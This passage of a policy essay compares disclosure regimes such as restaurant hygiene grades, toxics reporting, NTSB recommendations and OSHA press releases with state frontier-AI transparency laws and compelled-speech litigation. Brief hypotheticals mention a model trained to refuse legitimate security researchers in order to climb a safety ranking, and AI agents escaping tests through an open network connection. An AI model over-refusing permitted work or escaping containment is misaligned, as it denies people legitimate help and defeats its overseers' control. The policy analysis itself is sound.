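In January 1998, after a television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades of A, B or C to display. Cities within the county made display compulsory at different times, so Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie could compare the cities in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Inspection scores rose. Revenue grew by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

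Restaurant hygiene grading was for years one of the best-known successes of disclosure, but the estimate of its effect on illness turned out to be wrong. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) added more hospital records and data on illnesses that doctors have to report. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so hospital admissions would have fallen anyway. The paper also checked other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same drop.

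The revenue figures still suggest that diners read the cards. The higher inspection scores are weaker evidence, because inspectors can be generous when a grade matters to the owner. Ho's earlier *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) found that virtually every restaurant in San Diego had an A. A simple grade in the right place can affect what customers do, but officials also need to collect a separate measure of the harm, starting several years before the law takes effect.

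Mandatory disclosure can change what a firm does even when its customers can't switch to a competitor, as with water suppliers. From the late 1990s, Congress required these suppliers to report contaminants and violations annually. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. Those serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to their customers, while smaller ones could generally use a newspaper or a public notice. The suppliers that had to mail their reports cut total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

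Large suppliers differ from small ones in other ways, which may explain part of the gap. But the result suggests that it matters a lot whether customers receive a report in the post or have to look for it. It also suggests that a company may respond to embarrassment even if it can't lose customers. A water manager has to face the town council, and might prefer to fix the problem before the report goes out.

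### Better figures without better conduct

After a toxic gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress required many American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they released every year. The Environmental Protection Agency published the first figures from this Toxics Release Inventory in 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

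Reported releases fell by nearly half in about ten years. This figure may overstate the inventory's effect, because there were no comparable figures from before it began and factories could estimate their own releases. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from the agency's air monitors and found that the readings did not always show the large reductions companies claimed. Factories also stop reporting a chemical when their use of it falls below a threshold, even if they still release some. Lori Bennear calculated in 2008 that this could account for up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

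When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for coronary bypass operations in the early 1990s, surgeons could improve their figures by refusing the riskiest patients. The rates were adjusted for how ill the patients had been, but a surgeon can see things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out. In a survey by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 63 per cent of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Yet a later survey by the same researchers found that only 12 per cent of bypass patients had known about the report before their operation.

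Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, measured the effect using records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared the two states with the rest of the country, before and after publication. They also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, with or without surgery, because hospitals' choices about whom to operate on don't affect who is in that group. After publication, the patients who had bypass surgery in the two states were healthier, with hospital bills for the year before surgery about 4 to 5 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. More heart-attack patients had surgery, but the extra operations went to the less ill. Some very ill patients went to better-suited hospitals, but costs rose overall and the sickest patients did worse. The study ended within a few years of publication, so it can't rule out that surgeons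 improved later.

Similarly, if officials ranked models by how rarely they help attackers, an AI developer could move up the ranking by training its model to refuse legitimate security researchers too. Anyone comparing developers would therefore have to record both a company's score and what it gave up to improve that score.

### What three states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The law covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

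These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what they do about them, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is one that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also follow their framework, so a company that could once drop a promise whenever it liked must now publish and justify the change.

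Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that she signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

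| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework duty starts on 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Published with each new model | Release date, intended uses, restrictions and other basic facts | Similar | Similar |
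| Large developers also publish | Safety framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside testers | Similar | Similar, with machine-readable summaries |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

All three laws also require developers to report serious incidents. Where California and New York differ, Illinois generally chose the stricter version, according to DLA Piper (2026). It copied California's whistleblower protections, which New York lacks, and added independent audits. Illinois also requires large developers to file disclosure statements with its emergency management agency, which can publish a list of those that comply (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). Of everything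 in the three laws, this list is the most like a restaurant grade because a corporate buyer could check it quickly, but it wouldn't show how good a developer's framework is.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the laws cover practically every major frontier developer in the world.

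The fines are unlikely to deter any of the developers. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the highest fine for a single violation in New York or Illinois is 0.015 per cent of that revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3 per cent. The effect of the state laws therefore depends heavily on what readers do with the disclosed information.

To satisfy opponents, California legislators weakened the state's law before passing it, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the state's technology department will recommend changes to the legislature each year. Relying on the legislature to update the definition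 could be a problem if developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute. Such models would fall below the compute threshold and disappear from public view, like the factories that dropped out of the toxics inventory.

Developers can also black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires a developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Readers can then at least see that something is missing, and the attorney general can ask for it later.

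### Who reads a safety framework

Most chatbot users will never read the developer's safety framework. A bank or hospital choosing a model might, since its purchasing staff already send suppliers security questionnaires and could add questions about the framework. They could switch to another developer or insist on better contract terms. But they will mostly ask about risks to their own organisation.

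Investors can sell their shares or refuse to put in more money. They reacted to the toxics inventory because it gave them figures for a liability they had underestimated. A framework mainly describes procedures, so an investor would learn more from the number of serious incidents or the cost of fixing them. Insurers need similar figures to set premiums. They could charge less to a developer that publishes better evidence, but they have no reason to read a framework if they exclude AI risks from their policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them do this for corporate policies.

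A developer's own staff may be the most important readers of its framework, because they can tell whether the company is doing what it says, which outsiders can't learn from any document. An engineer can see that the framework promises a week of testing and the team got two days. California protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law, and Illinois will do the same. The framework can also affect employees' work directly, since somebody has to run the promised tests and record the results.

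Journalists and campaign groups can explain a long document to others. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's framework with the safety documents for a new coding model and accused the company of leaving out safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute was possible only because OpenAI had published both documents, but nobody could settle it by reading them.

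Disclosed information can also be too general for the person who needs it. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers what an illustrator could learn from one. She might find out where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it. But the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, so she may still not know whether the developer trained the model on her drawings.

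California seems to have intended the disclosures under SB 53 mainly for legislators. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, and officials check their claims. Several contributors to the report now work for AI companies or the California government, so they know the subject well but are not entirely independent.

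This is close to how the Massachusetts railroad board operated, with the possibility of new legislation behind its recommendations. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California proposed further AI laws on 18 November 2026, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. A developer that wants to avoid stricter rules therefore has some reason to show legislators that its framework works, but also a reason to show them only what looks good. This is why Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to build up its capacity to check what developers show.

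### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Judges usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that compels speech, which means the law must serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass this test. Companies get less protection when they talk about what they sell, so a disclosure case often depends on whether the judge thinks the information is commercial speech.

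In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they could still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those costs. A state can require a business to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Under the stricter test from *Central Hudson* (1980), the state has to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

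The Supreme Court made the easier test less useful to states in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, including ones opposed to abortion, to tell women that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court said abortion was hardly an uncontroversial topic. As Lawfare explains, companies can now argue that the easier test does not apply even to a plain fact if the subject is controversial.

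The social network X won on similar grounds against AB 587, a California law that made large platforms report how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The California Attorney General's *Answering Brief* argued that the reports were commercial speech and that *Zauderer* applied. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. It held that the law made a company express opinions on contested political subjects and would probably fail strict scrutiny. California settled a few months later and agreed not to enforce those reporting requirements.

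Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, then challenged AB 2013, the law on training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought it probably concerned commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between models. For example, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test and found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. Further evidence might show that such general summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California had asked for more than it needed.

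California told the appeals court that the law serves an important interest in transparency (Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which more often defends speakers against the government, supported the state. It argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the companies control almost all the information about how their systems work, and that people need some of it to make decisions as consumers and citizens. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not ruled by the end of the month.

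A climate case may matter more for safety frameworks. On 9 November 2026, another Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California laws that make large companies report on climate change. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) explains that the panel let the state require figures for greenhouse gas emissions from a company itself and from the energy it buys, but held that the state probably could not require figures for the emissions of suppliers and customers. The panel also objected to requiring companies to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change, because this forced them to make subjective predictions about a politically contested issue. The judges said California could have encouraged companies to publish such reports voluntarily.

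SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and judgments. A model's release date and the involvement of outside testers are facts about the company's own business, much like its emissions. The requirement to summarize catastrophic-risk assessments is more vulnerable to challenge, because the summaries include judgments about what might happen, and people disagree politically about how dangerous AI is. A developer could add that leading companies published safety frameworks before any state required them to.

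The state could reasonably answer that a framework describes what a company itself intends to do. SB 53 lets the company choose its own thresholds and methods, and doesn't require it to say that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer that thinks the risk is tiny can say so and explain how it tested this. But a state that wants to be safer in court could ask for more facts and fewer predictions. It could require developers to list which tests they ran, how many attempts they allowed and what the results were. Investors and insurers would also find these facts easier to compare.

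The Supreme Court may change the rules for all these laws. In a March 2026 *Amicus Brief*, xAI told the justices that the Ninth Circuit had radically expanded the definition of commercial speech and weakened the test for it. In June the Court asked the federal government whether it should hear a challenge to an Oregon law that makes drug companies disclose pricing information (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). The judges hearing xAI's appeal cited the Ninth Circuit's decision to uphold a drug-pricing law, so a reversal would weaken California's defence of AB 2013 and probably of SB 53.

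## Government reports that name problems and recommend changes

Each developer writes its own safety framework, so a reader comparing two of them may not be able to tell which company is more careful. A government body with access to the companies' records can apply one definition of an incident to all of them, compare them, work out why something went wrong, tell a named company what to change, and publish the company's answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has done most of this for transport accidents since 1967, although it can't order anyone to follow its recommendations.

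### How the transportation board works

In 1974 Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation because the department regulates transport and investigators may find fault with it. The president nominates the board's five members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. Board staff investigate every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents on railroads, roads, ships and pipelines.

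In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. Investigators found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the plane. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, workers had opened the panel during manufacturing without making the required record, and then closed it without the bolts. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and supervision. It also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, for not ensuring that Boeing dealt with repeated faults of this kind. The NTSB made 19 new recommendations to Boeing and the FAA.

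Other manufacturers can't learn much from hearing that Boeing forgot four bolts, but they can check whether their own workers record every part they remove. Similarly, if an AI agent escapes from a test because someone left a network connection open, other developers need to know why nobody noticed.

Federal law requires some recipients of recommendations to respond. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to tell the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in writing whether he will adopt a recommendation fully, partly or not at all. He must give a timetable for whatever he adopts and reasons for whatever he refuses. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free public database.

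This duty does not extend to companies. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks every recipient to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. The NTSB then decides whether the reply is acceptable and gives the recommendation a public status. According to the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, "Open—Unacceptable Response" can mean that the recipient is moving too slowly, or that it disagrees and the NTSB wants it to reconsider.

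Companies often do what the NTSB asks. In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people on board. A missing lock ring had allowed part of the tail controls to come apart. De Havilland Canada, the manufacturer, changed its maintenance manual so that mechanics must fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the part, instead of judging for themselves whether the old one will do. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* presents this as a success, but the agency did not close the recommendations until April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

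Some changes come sooner because investigators talk to the people involved. In 2025 the NTSB counted 356 safety improvements it prompted without a formal recommendation. For example, after a light rail vehicle hit the bumping post at the end of the line in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator worked with investigators and cut the approach speed from 15 miles per hour to 5.

### How often recipients comply

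The NTSB reports that recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. This is impressive for a body that can only recommend, but the figure leaves out recommendations that are still open, and the NTSB decides when to close them. The rate also appears to be cumulative, because the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent for every year from 1988 to 2008, which is too steady for separate annual results. It is therefore a poor measure of how recipients behave now.

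In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, according to its annual report. (Its website gives lower figures, 67 and 9.) The annual report breaks down the results for the federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard, and subtracting them gives the results for everyone else, including companies, states and trade associations:

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable, 2025 | Closed as unacceptable, 2025 | Open with an unacceptable response, end of 2025 |
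|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Other transport agencies and the Coast Guard | 17 | 1 | 37 |
| Everyone else | 77 | 5 | Not given |

The federal agencies satisfied the NTSB in 84 per cent of these cases and everyone else did so in 94 per cent, even though the law on replies covers only the Department of Transportation. But the percentages come from a small number of cases in one year, and the agencies may get harder requests. A company can rewrite a manual by itself, while an agency changing the rules for a whole industry has to consider the cost and deal with objections. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that hundreds of recommendations have waited for years while agencies weighed the benefits against the costs.

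This delay can be deadly. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB had long urged the FAA, including after a 2019 collision in Alaska, to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. The FAA required aircraft in some airspace to broadcast their position, but not to receive other aircraft's broadcasts. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that the Washington accident would not have happened if the jet had carried the receiver, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

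The collision made people listen, as the Revere collision had, and the government moved faster. In March 2025 the NTSB made urgent recommendations about the helicopter route near the airport, and Homendy says the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The NTSB's final report made 50 more recommendations. The NTSB also criticised a House of Representatives bill that did not go far enough, and helped its sponsors revise it. The revised text would require the FAA and two government departments to act, according to an NTSB statement (2026).

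### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence that official publicity can change companies' conduct comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. OSHA and its state counterparts visit fewer than 1 per cent of workplaces in a year, so it matters a lot whether uninspected workplaces learn from the inspections of others.

In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not make these cutoffs public. The releases named the workplace and described the violations, and OSHA sent them to local newspapers and the trade press.

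Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the penalty cutoffs for press releases as a kind of natural experiment. A factory with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first gets a press release, so Johnson could compare other workplaces near each. After a press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations. The reduction was about 36 per cent within ten kilometres and 30 per cent within fifty, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). There were also fewer injuries, so the improvement was not limited to paperwork.

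Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017), an earlier draft, put the number at 40 or more, which shows how much the estimate depends on the method. Violations are also hard to measure at workplaces that inspectors never visit, which Johnson discusses in an appendix. But even if the number is only 40, a press release takes far less work than the inspections needed to match its effect.

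The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that employers made large improvements after a press release in areas with strong unions, but none in areas with weak unions. Bad publicity probably gave workers an argument for safer conditions, but employers could ignore it where workers lacked a strong union to help them press it.

AI developers have few unionised staff, but they compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, who could threaten to leave after a damning report. That threat might have an effect similar to union pressure, though nobody has tested this. Distance should matter less, since every frontier developer follows news about the others. A bigger difference is that OSHA's press releases described violations of the law and the penalties for them. A report about a developer that has broken no law would frighten its competitors less.

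### Indonesia's pollution ratings

The NTSB mostly investigates one accident at a time, whereas Indonesia's environment agency tried comparing companies. In June 1995 it launched the Program for Pollution Control, Evaluation and Rating, known as PROPER, and rated 187 plants in a pilot study, according to the World Bank's *Empowerment Case Studies*. On the scale described in the book *Environmental Regulation and Public Disclosure*, gold meant excellent, green very good and blue good. Red meant that a plant was not complying with the rules, and black that it was damaging the environment. Officials announced the ratings at a press conference, and people who could not interpret a table of chemical concentrations could easily understand a local factory's color rating.

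In *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (2004), López, Sterner and Afsah found that plants cut their emissions immediately, especially those with poor records, and later cut them further. In the 2007 version, they compared rated plants with a control group, which makes it more likely that the programme caused the change. However, they measured the concentration of pollution in milligrams per litre, which a plant can lower by using more water without releasing less pollution.

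Many managers of the rated plants had not known how much their plants polluted. *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?* (Afsah, Blackman and Ratunanda, 2004) surveyed the plants and found that better information about their own emissions was one of the main reasons they cut pollution. Officials can therefore do some good just by making a company measure something. An AI developer that has to count its agents' escapes might find problems that its managers would want to fix even if nobody else saw the figures.

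The World Bank describes the programme's ratings as part of a wider effort that included monitoring and enforcement, so a plant with a red rating risked enforcement action as well as damage to its reputation. The programme collapsed in 1998 during the Asian financial crisis, and the government had to revive it later.

Officials would find it harder to give AI developers colour ratings, because Indonesia already had pollution rules to judge plants against, while AI developers have mostly written their own standards. Government institutes publish test results for some models, but buyers still can't tell from them at a glance which company to avoid.

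### The report on Microsoft

In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, investigated the breach. It could not subpoena anyone, so it had to rely on Microsoft's cooperation.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) was nevertheless severe. It concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred", that it followed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft, and that the company's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). Microsoft was unlikely to publish such a finding about how its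 own managers ran the company. The board urged Microsoft to publish its plans for fundamental security reforms (Urgent Communications, *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*).

Microsoft's main response was the Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve security across the company. In the post *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a board member, praised Microsoft for significant efforts to replace outdated technology and strengthen basic security. But the post is dated 6 April 2024, only days after the report came out, so Microsoft must have started this work earlier, perhaps because of the hack itself or because it knew what investigators were asking.

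It is hard to tell what the report added. The board had no public database like the NTSB's, where a reader could look up each recommendation, Microsoft's reply and whether the board was satisfied with it. Anyone checking whether Microsoft had carried out the recommendations would have to rely largely on the company's own account.

The board was also politically vulnerable. President Biden created it by executive order, so a later president could abolish it without Congress's approval. Members of such a board may hesitate to criticise a company with allies in the White House, and a company that expects the board to be abolished can put off making the changes it recommends.

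### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

AI developers need a lot of computing power, and many get it from cloud companies that also invest in them. In January 2024 the FTC used its section 6(b) power to demand information about these deals from Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether the deals could harm competition.

A year later, FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. They also developed their own AI models, so each was its partner's investor, supplier and competitor.

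The FTC reported that cloud companies' investments had given them a share of the profits, rights to be consulted, some control over their partners, and some exclusivity. Staff warned that the partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers. Outsiders knew about the deals but could not compare their terms without access to the contracts.

The report was much less useful for changing what the companies did. It discussed possible effects on competition but expressly made no judgment about whether anyone had broken the law. The FTC also redacted the public version, so readers couldn't check all of the evidence. The report gave developers little if any advice to follow, and nobody had to reply to it.

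The timing was also poor, because the FTC voted to release the report on 17 January 2025, three days before a new president took office. Andrew Ferguson, who was about to become chairman, supported the release only in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The companies were unlikely to worry much about a report that the next chairman had publicly criticised. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* predicted that the new leadership would still examine the industry closely, but nobody appears to have traced any later change in the partnerships to the report.

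### An investigation board for AI

The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested a national board to investigate harmful algorithms. The Federation of American Scientists has since made a more modest proposal, asking Congress for a federal system for reporting AI incidents. It argues that the existing databases, run by outside groups and an international organisation, are not complete or reliable enough for government use.

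A reporting system could show that several companies had the same kind of accident, but someone would still have to find out why. Outside researchers published reports on the Hugging Face attack, but they depended on OpenAI's cooperation. A board with its own legal powers could investigate a company even if it didn't want to cooperate.

Congress could model an AI board largely on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), creating it by statute, giving its members fixed terms and letting it publish reports without the president's permission, which the Bureau of Corporations needed. Congress could also improve on the NTSB's design by requiring companies to reply to recommendations. This requirement would be easiest to defend against a compelled-speech challenge if companies had to state only whether they will adopt a recommendation and by when.

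The board would have to work faster than the NTSB. Investigators took nearly 18 months to finish their report on the Boeing panel, and planes of the same type were still flying when they did. Over the same period, an AI developer might replace the model involved in an accident several times. The board could issue urgent recommendations first, as the NTSB did less than six weeks after the Washington collision, and explain the underlying causes later.

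If Boeing ignores an NTSB recommendation, the FAA can turn it into a binding rule. No federal agency has comparable power over AI developers, so an AI board whose advice a company rejected could only take its case to the public and to legislators, as the Massachusetts railroad commissioners did.

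## Informal pressure: requests, warnings and voluntary commitments

Officials often ask a company to change something long before they publish anything about it, and many companies agree even when they could legally refuse. In 2026 the Trump administration got OpenAI to temporarily withhold a new model from most of its customers, and got six companies to sign a list of safety commitments, although no law required either.

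### When it pays to comply

Suppose a regulator asks a developer to limit what its agents can do until it has better safeguards, and hints at a lawsuit. The developer can compare the cost of the change, c, with what it expects to lose by refusing. That loss depends on the chance of a suit (q), the chance of losing it (w), the cost of a defeat (L) and the cost of defending the case (k), which the developer pays even if it wins. Complying is cheaper if

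c < q(wL + k)

Suppose the change costs $40 million. The developer thinks that defending a suit would cost $20 million and that it would have a 30 per cent chance of losing, which would cost another $500 million. A suit would therefore cost it $170 million on average. If it sees a 20 per cent chance of being sued for refusing, the expected cost of refusal is $34 million, so it does better to refuse. At 30 per cent the expected cost is $51 million, so it does better to comply. The break-even point is about 24 per cent.

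Officials can therefore change the developer's answer without any new law or evidence, by seeming more likely to sue. They can also weaken their own threat by announcing they would rather not regulate.

A regulator with a weak legal case can also get a developer to comply, if it asks for little enough. Suppose the developer is certain to win, so w is zero. A 30 per cent chance of a suit still costs it $6 million in expected legal bills, so it would save money by agreeing to any change that costs less than that, even one that no law requires.

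A threat is much stronger when the government can act without going to court first. If officials could impose the same $500 million loss with an order that takes effect at once, the developer would lose its 70 per cent chance of avoiding it in court. The threat would then outweigh a change costing $40 million if the chance of officials carrying it out were above about 8 per cent.

Real companies can't make this calculation precisely, because nobody knows q and managers may worry more about publicity or government contracts. A company may also refuse a request that is easy to meet because it expects more requests if it complies.

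### Stricter rules and bargaining power

In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published a model of how an industry can prevent a new law by voluntarily cutting pollution. Campaigners have to spend money on organising and lobbying, so they push for a law only if it would improve things enough to justify the cost. The industry can therefore clean up just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. The economists compared American states and found that factories cut toxic releases more where membership of conservation groups was growing, which made legislation a more serious threat. Both sides can gain because they avoid the cost of a political fight, but the campaigners get less than the law would have given them.

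Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli showed in 1998 that the result also depends on who has more bargaining power. For example, a company that faces a 50 per cent chance of a law costing it $100 million will accept any voluntary agreement that costs it less than $50 million. The regulator will accept any agreement it prefers to taking its chances with the legislature. Many agreements may suit both, and a regulator with little bargaining power will end up with one of the least demanding.

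The prospect of a stricter law in California now gives AI developers a reason to adopt safety measures voluntarily. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the proposals that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November would require independent testing throughout training and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. A developer that voluntarily hires outside testers now could tell legislators that a testing requirement is unnecessary. It could hardly make the same argument about the shutdown power, because no voluntary promise lets the state shut down a model against the company's wishes.

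### Wu's case for threats and Brito's reply

In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011), a law professor at Columbia University, defended agencies' use of threats, which most legal scholars regard as a way to avoid the proper procedure for making rules. He argued that threats are most useful when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. An agency that makes a rule too early may face a long fight in court and then be stuck with a bad rule for years. But if it waits, companies may settle on their business models before anyone has spoken for the public. A warning is quicker than a rule, and Wu thought an agency could usually withdraw it if it proved mistaken.

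One of his examples was a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Powell told internet providers to respect four freedoms of their users, including the freedom to use the applications of their choice. The FCC later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. Within a month, Madison River had promised to stop and paid $15,000.

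Jerry Brito, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, thought this looked more like a protection racket. In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014), he pointed out that Madison River never admitted wrongdoing, or even that the FCC had authority over the matter. Courts later found that the FCC lacked the power to impose such rules, but for a small company, paying $15,000 was probably much cheaper than challenging the FCC in court.

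Brito also thought Wu had left out an obvious alternative. An agency that lacks facts can investigate, and in an emergency it can make a rule by a faster procedure. An agency that knows too little to write a good rule also knows too little to make a good threat. Wu had played down the risk of a bad threat by saying that a company can ignore it, but companies don't usually ignore threats, which is why agencies make them.

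A company may also have trouble challenging a threat in court. When the Food and Drug Administration sends a company a warning letter and the company sues, the agency argues that it has not made a final decision, so a judge has nothing to review yet. Meanwhile, the agency has sometimes advised government buyers not to deal with companies that received these letters.

Wu accepted that officials can abuse threats and listed situations where they should avoid making them, such as when Congress has explicitly limited their power. Brito replied that nobody would enforce the list and that Powell's speech did not even follow it.

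Brito's longest example is weaker because the regulator was responding to injuries that had already happened, rather than guessing about future harm. Buckyballs were small, powerful magnets sold as a desk toy, and some children who swallowed them suffered blocked intestines. The Consumer Product Safety Commission asked for changes, and the manufacturer altered its labels and added warnings. Brito blames the commission's later threats for driving the company out of business.

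Brito is right that officials should investigate before they make demands, but an investigation can take months and a developer can release a model in an afternoon. Wu's argument works best for temporary requests. If officials mistakenly ask a developer to wait two weeks, it loses two weeks, but asking it to redesign its product on the same evidence could do far more harm and be hard to reverse.

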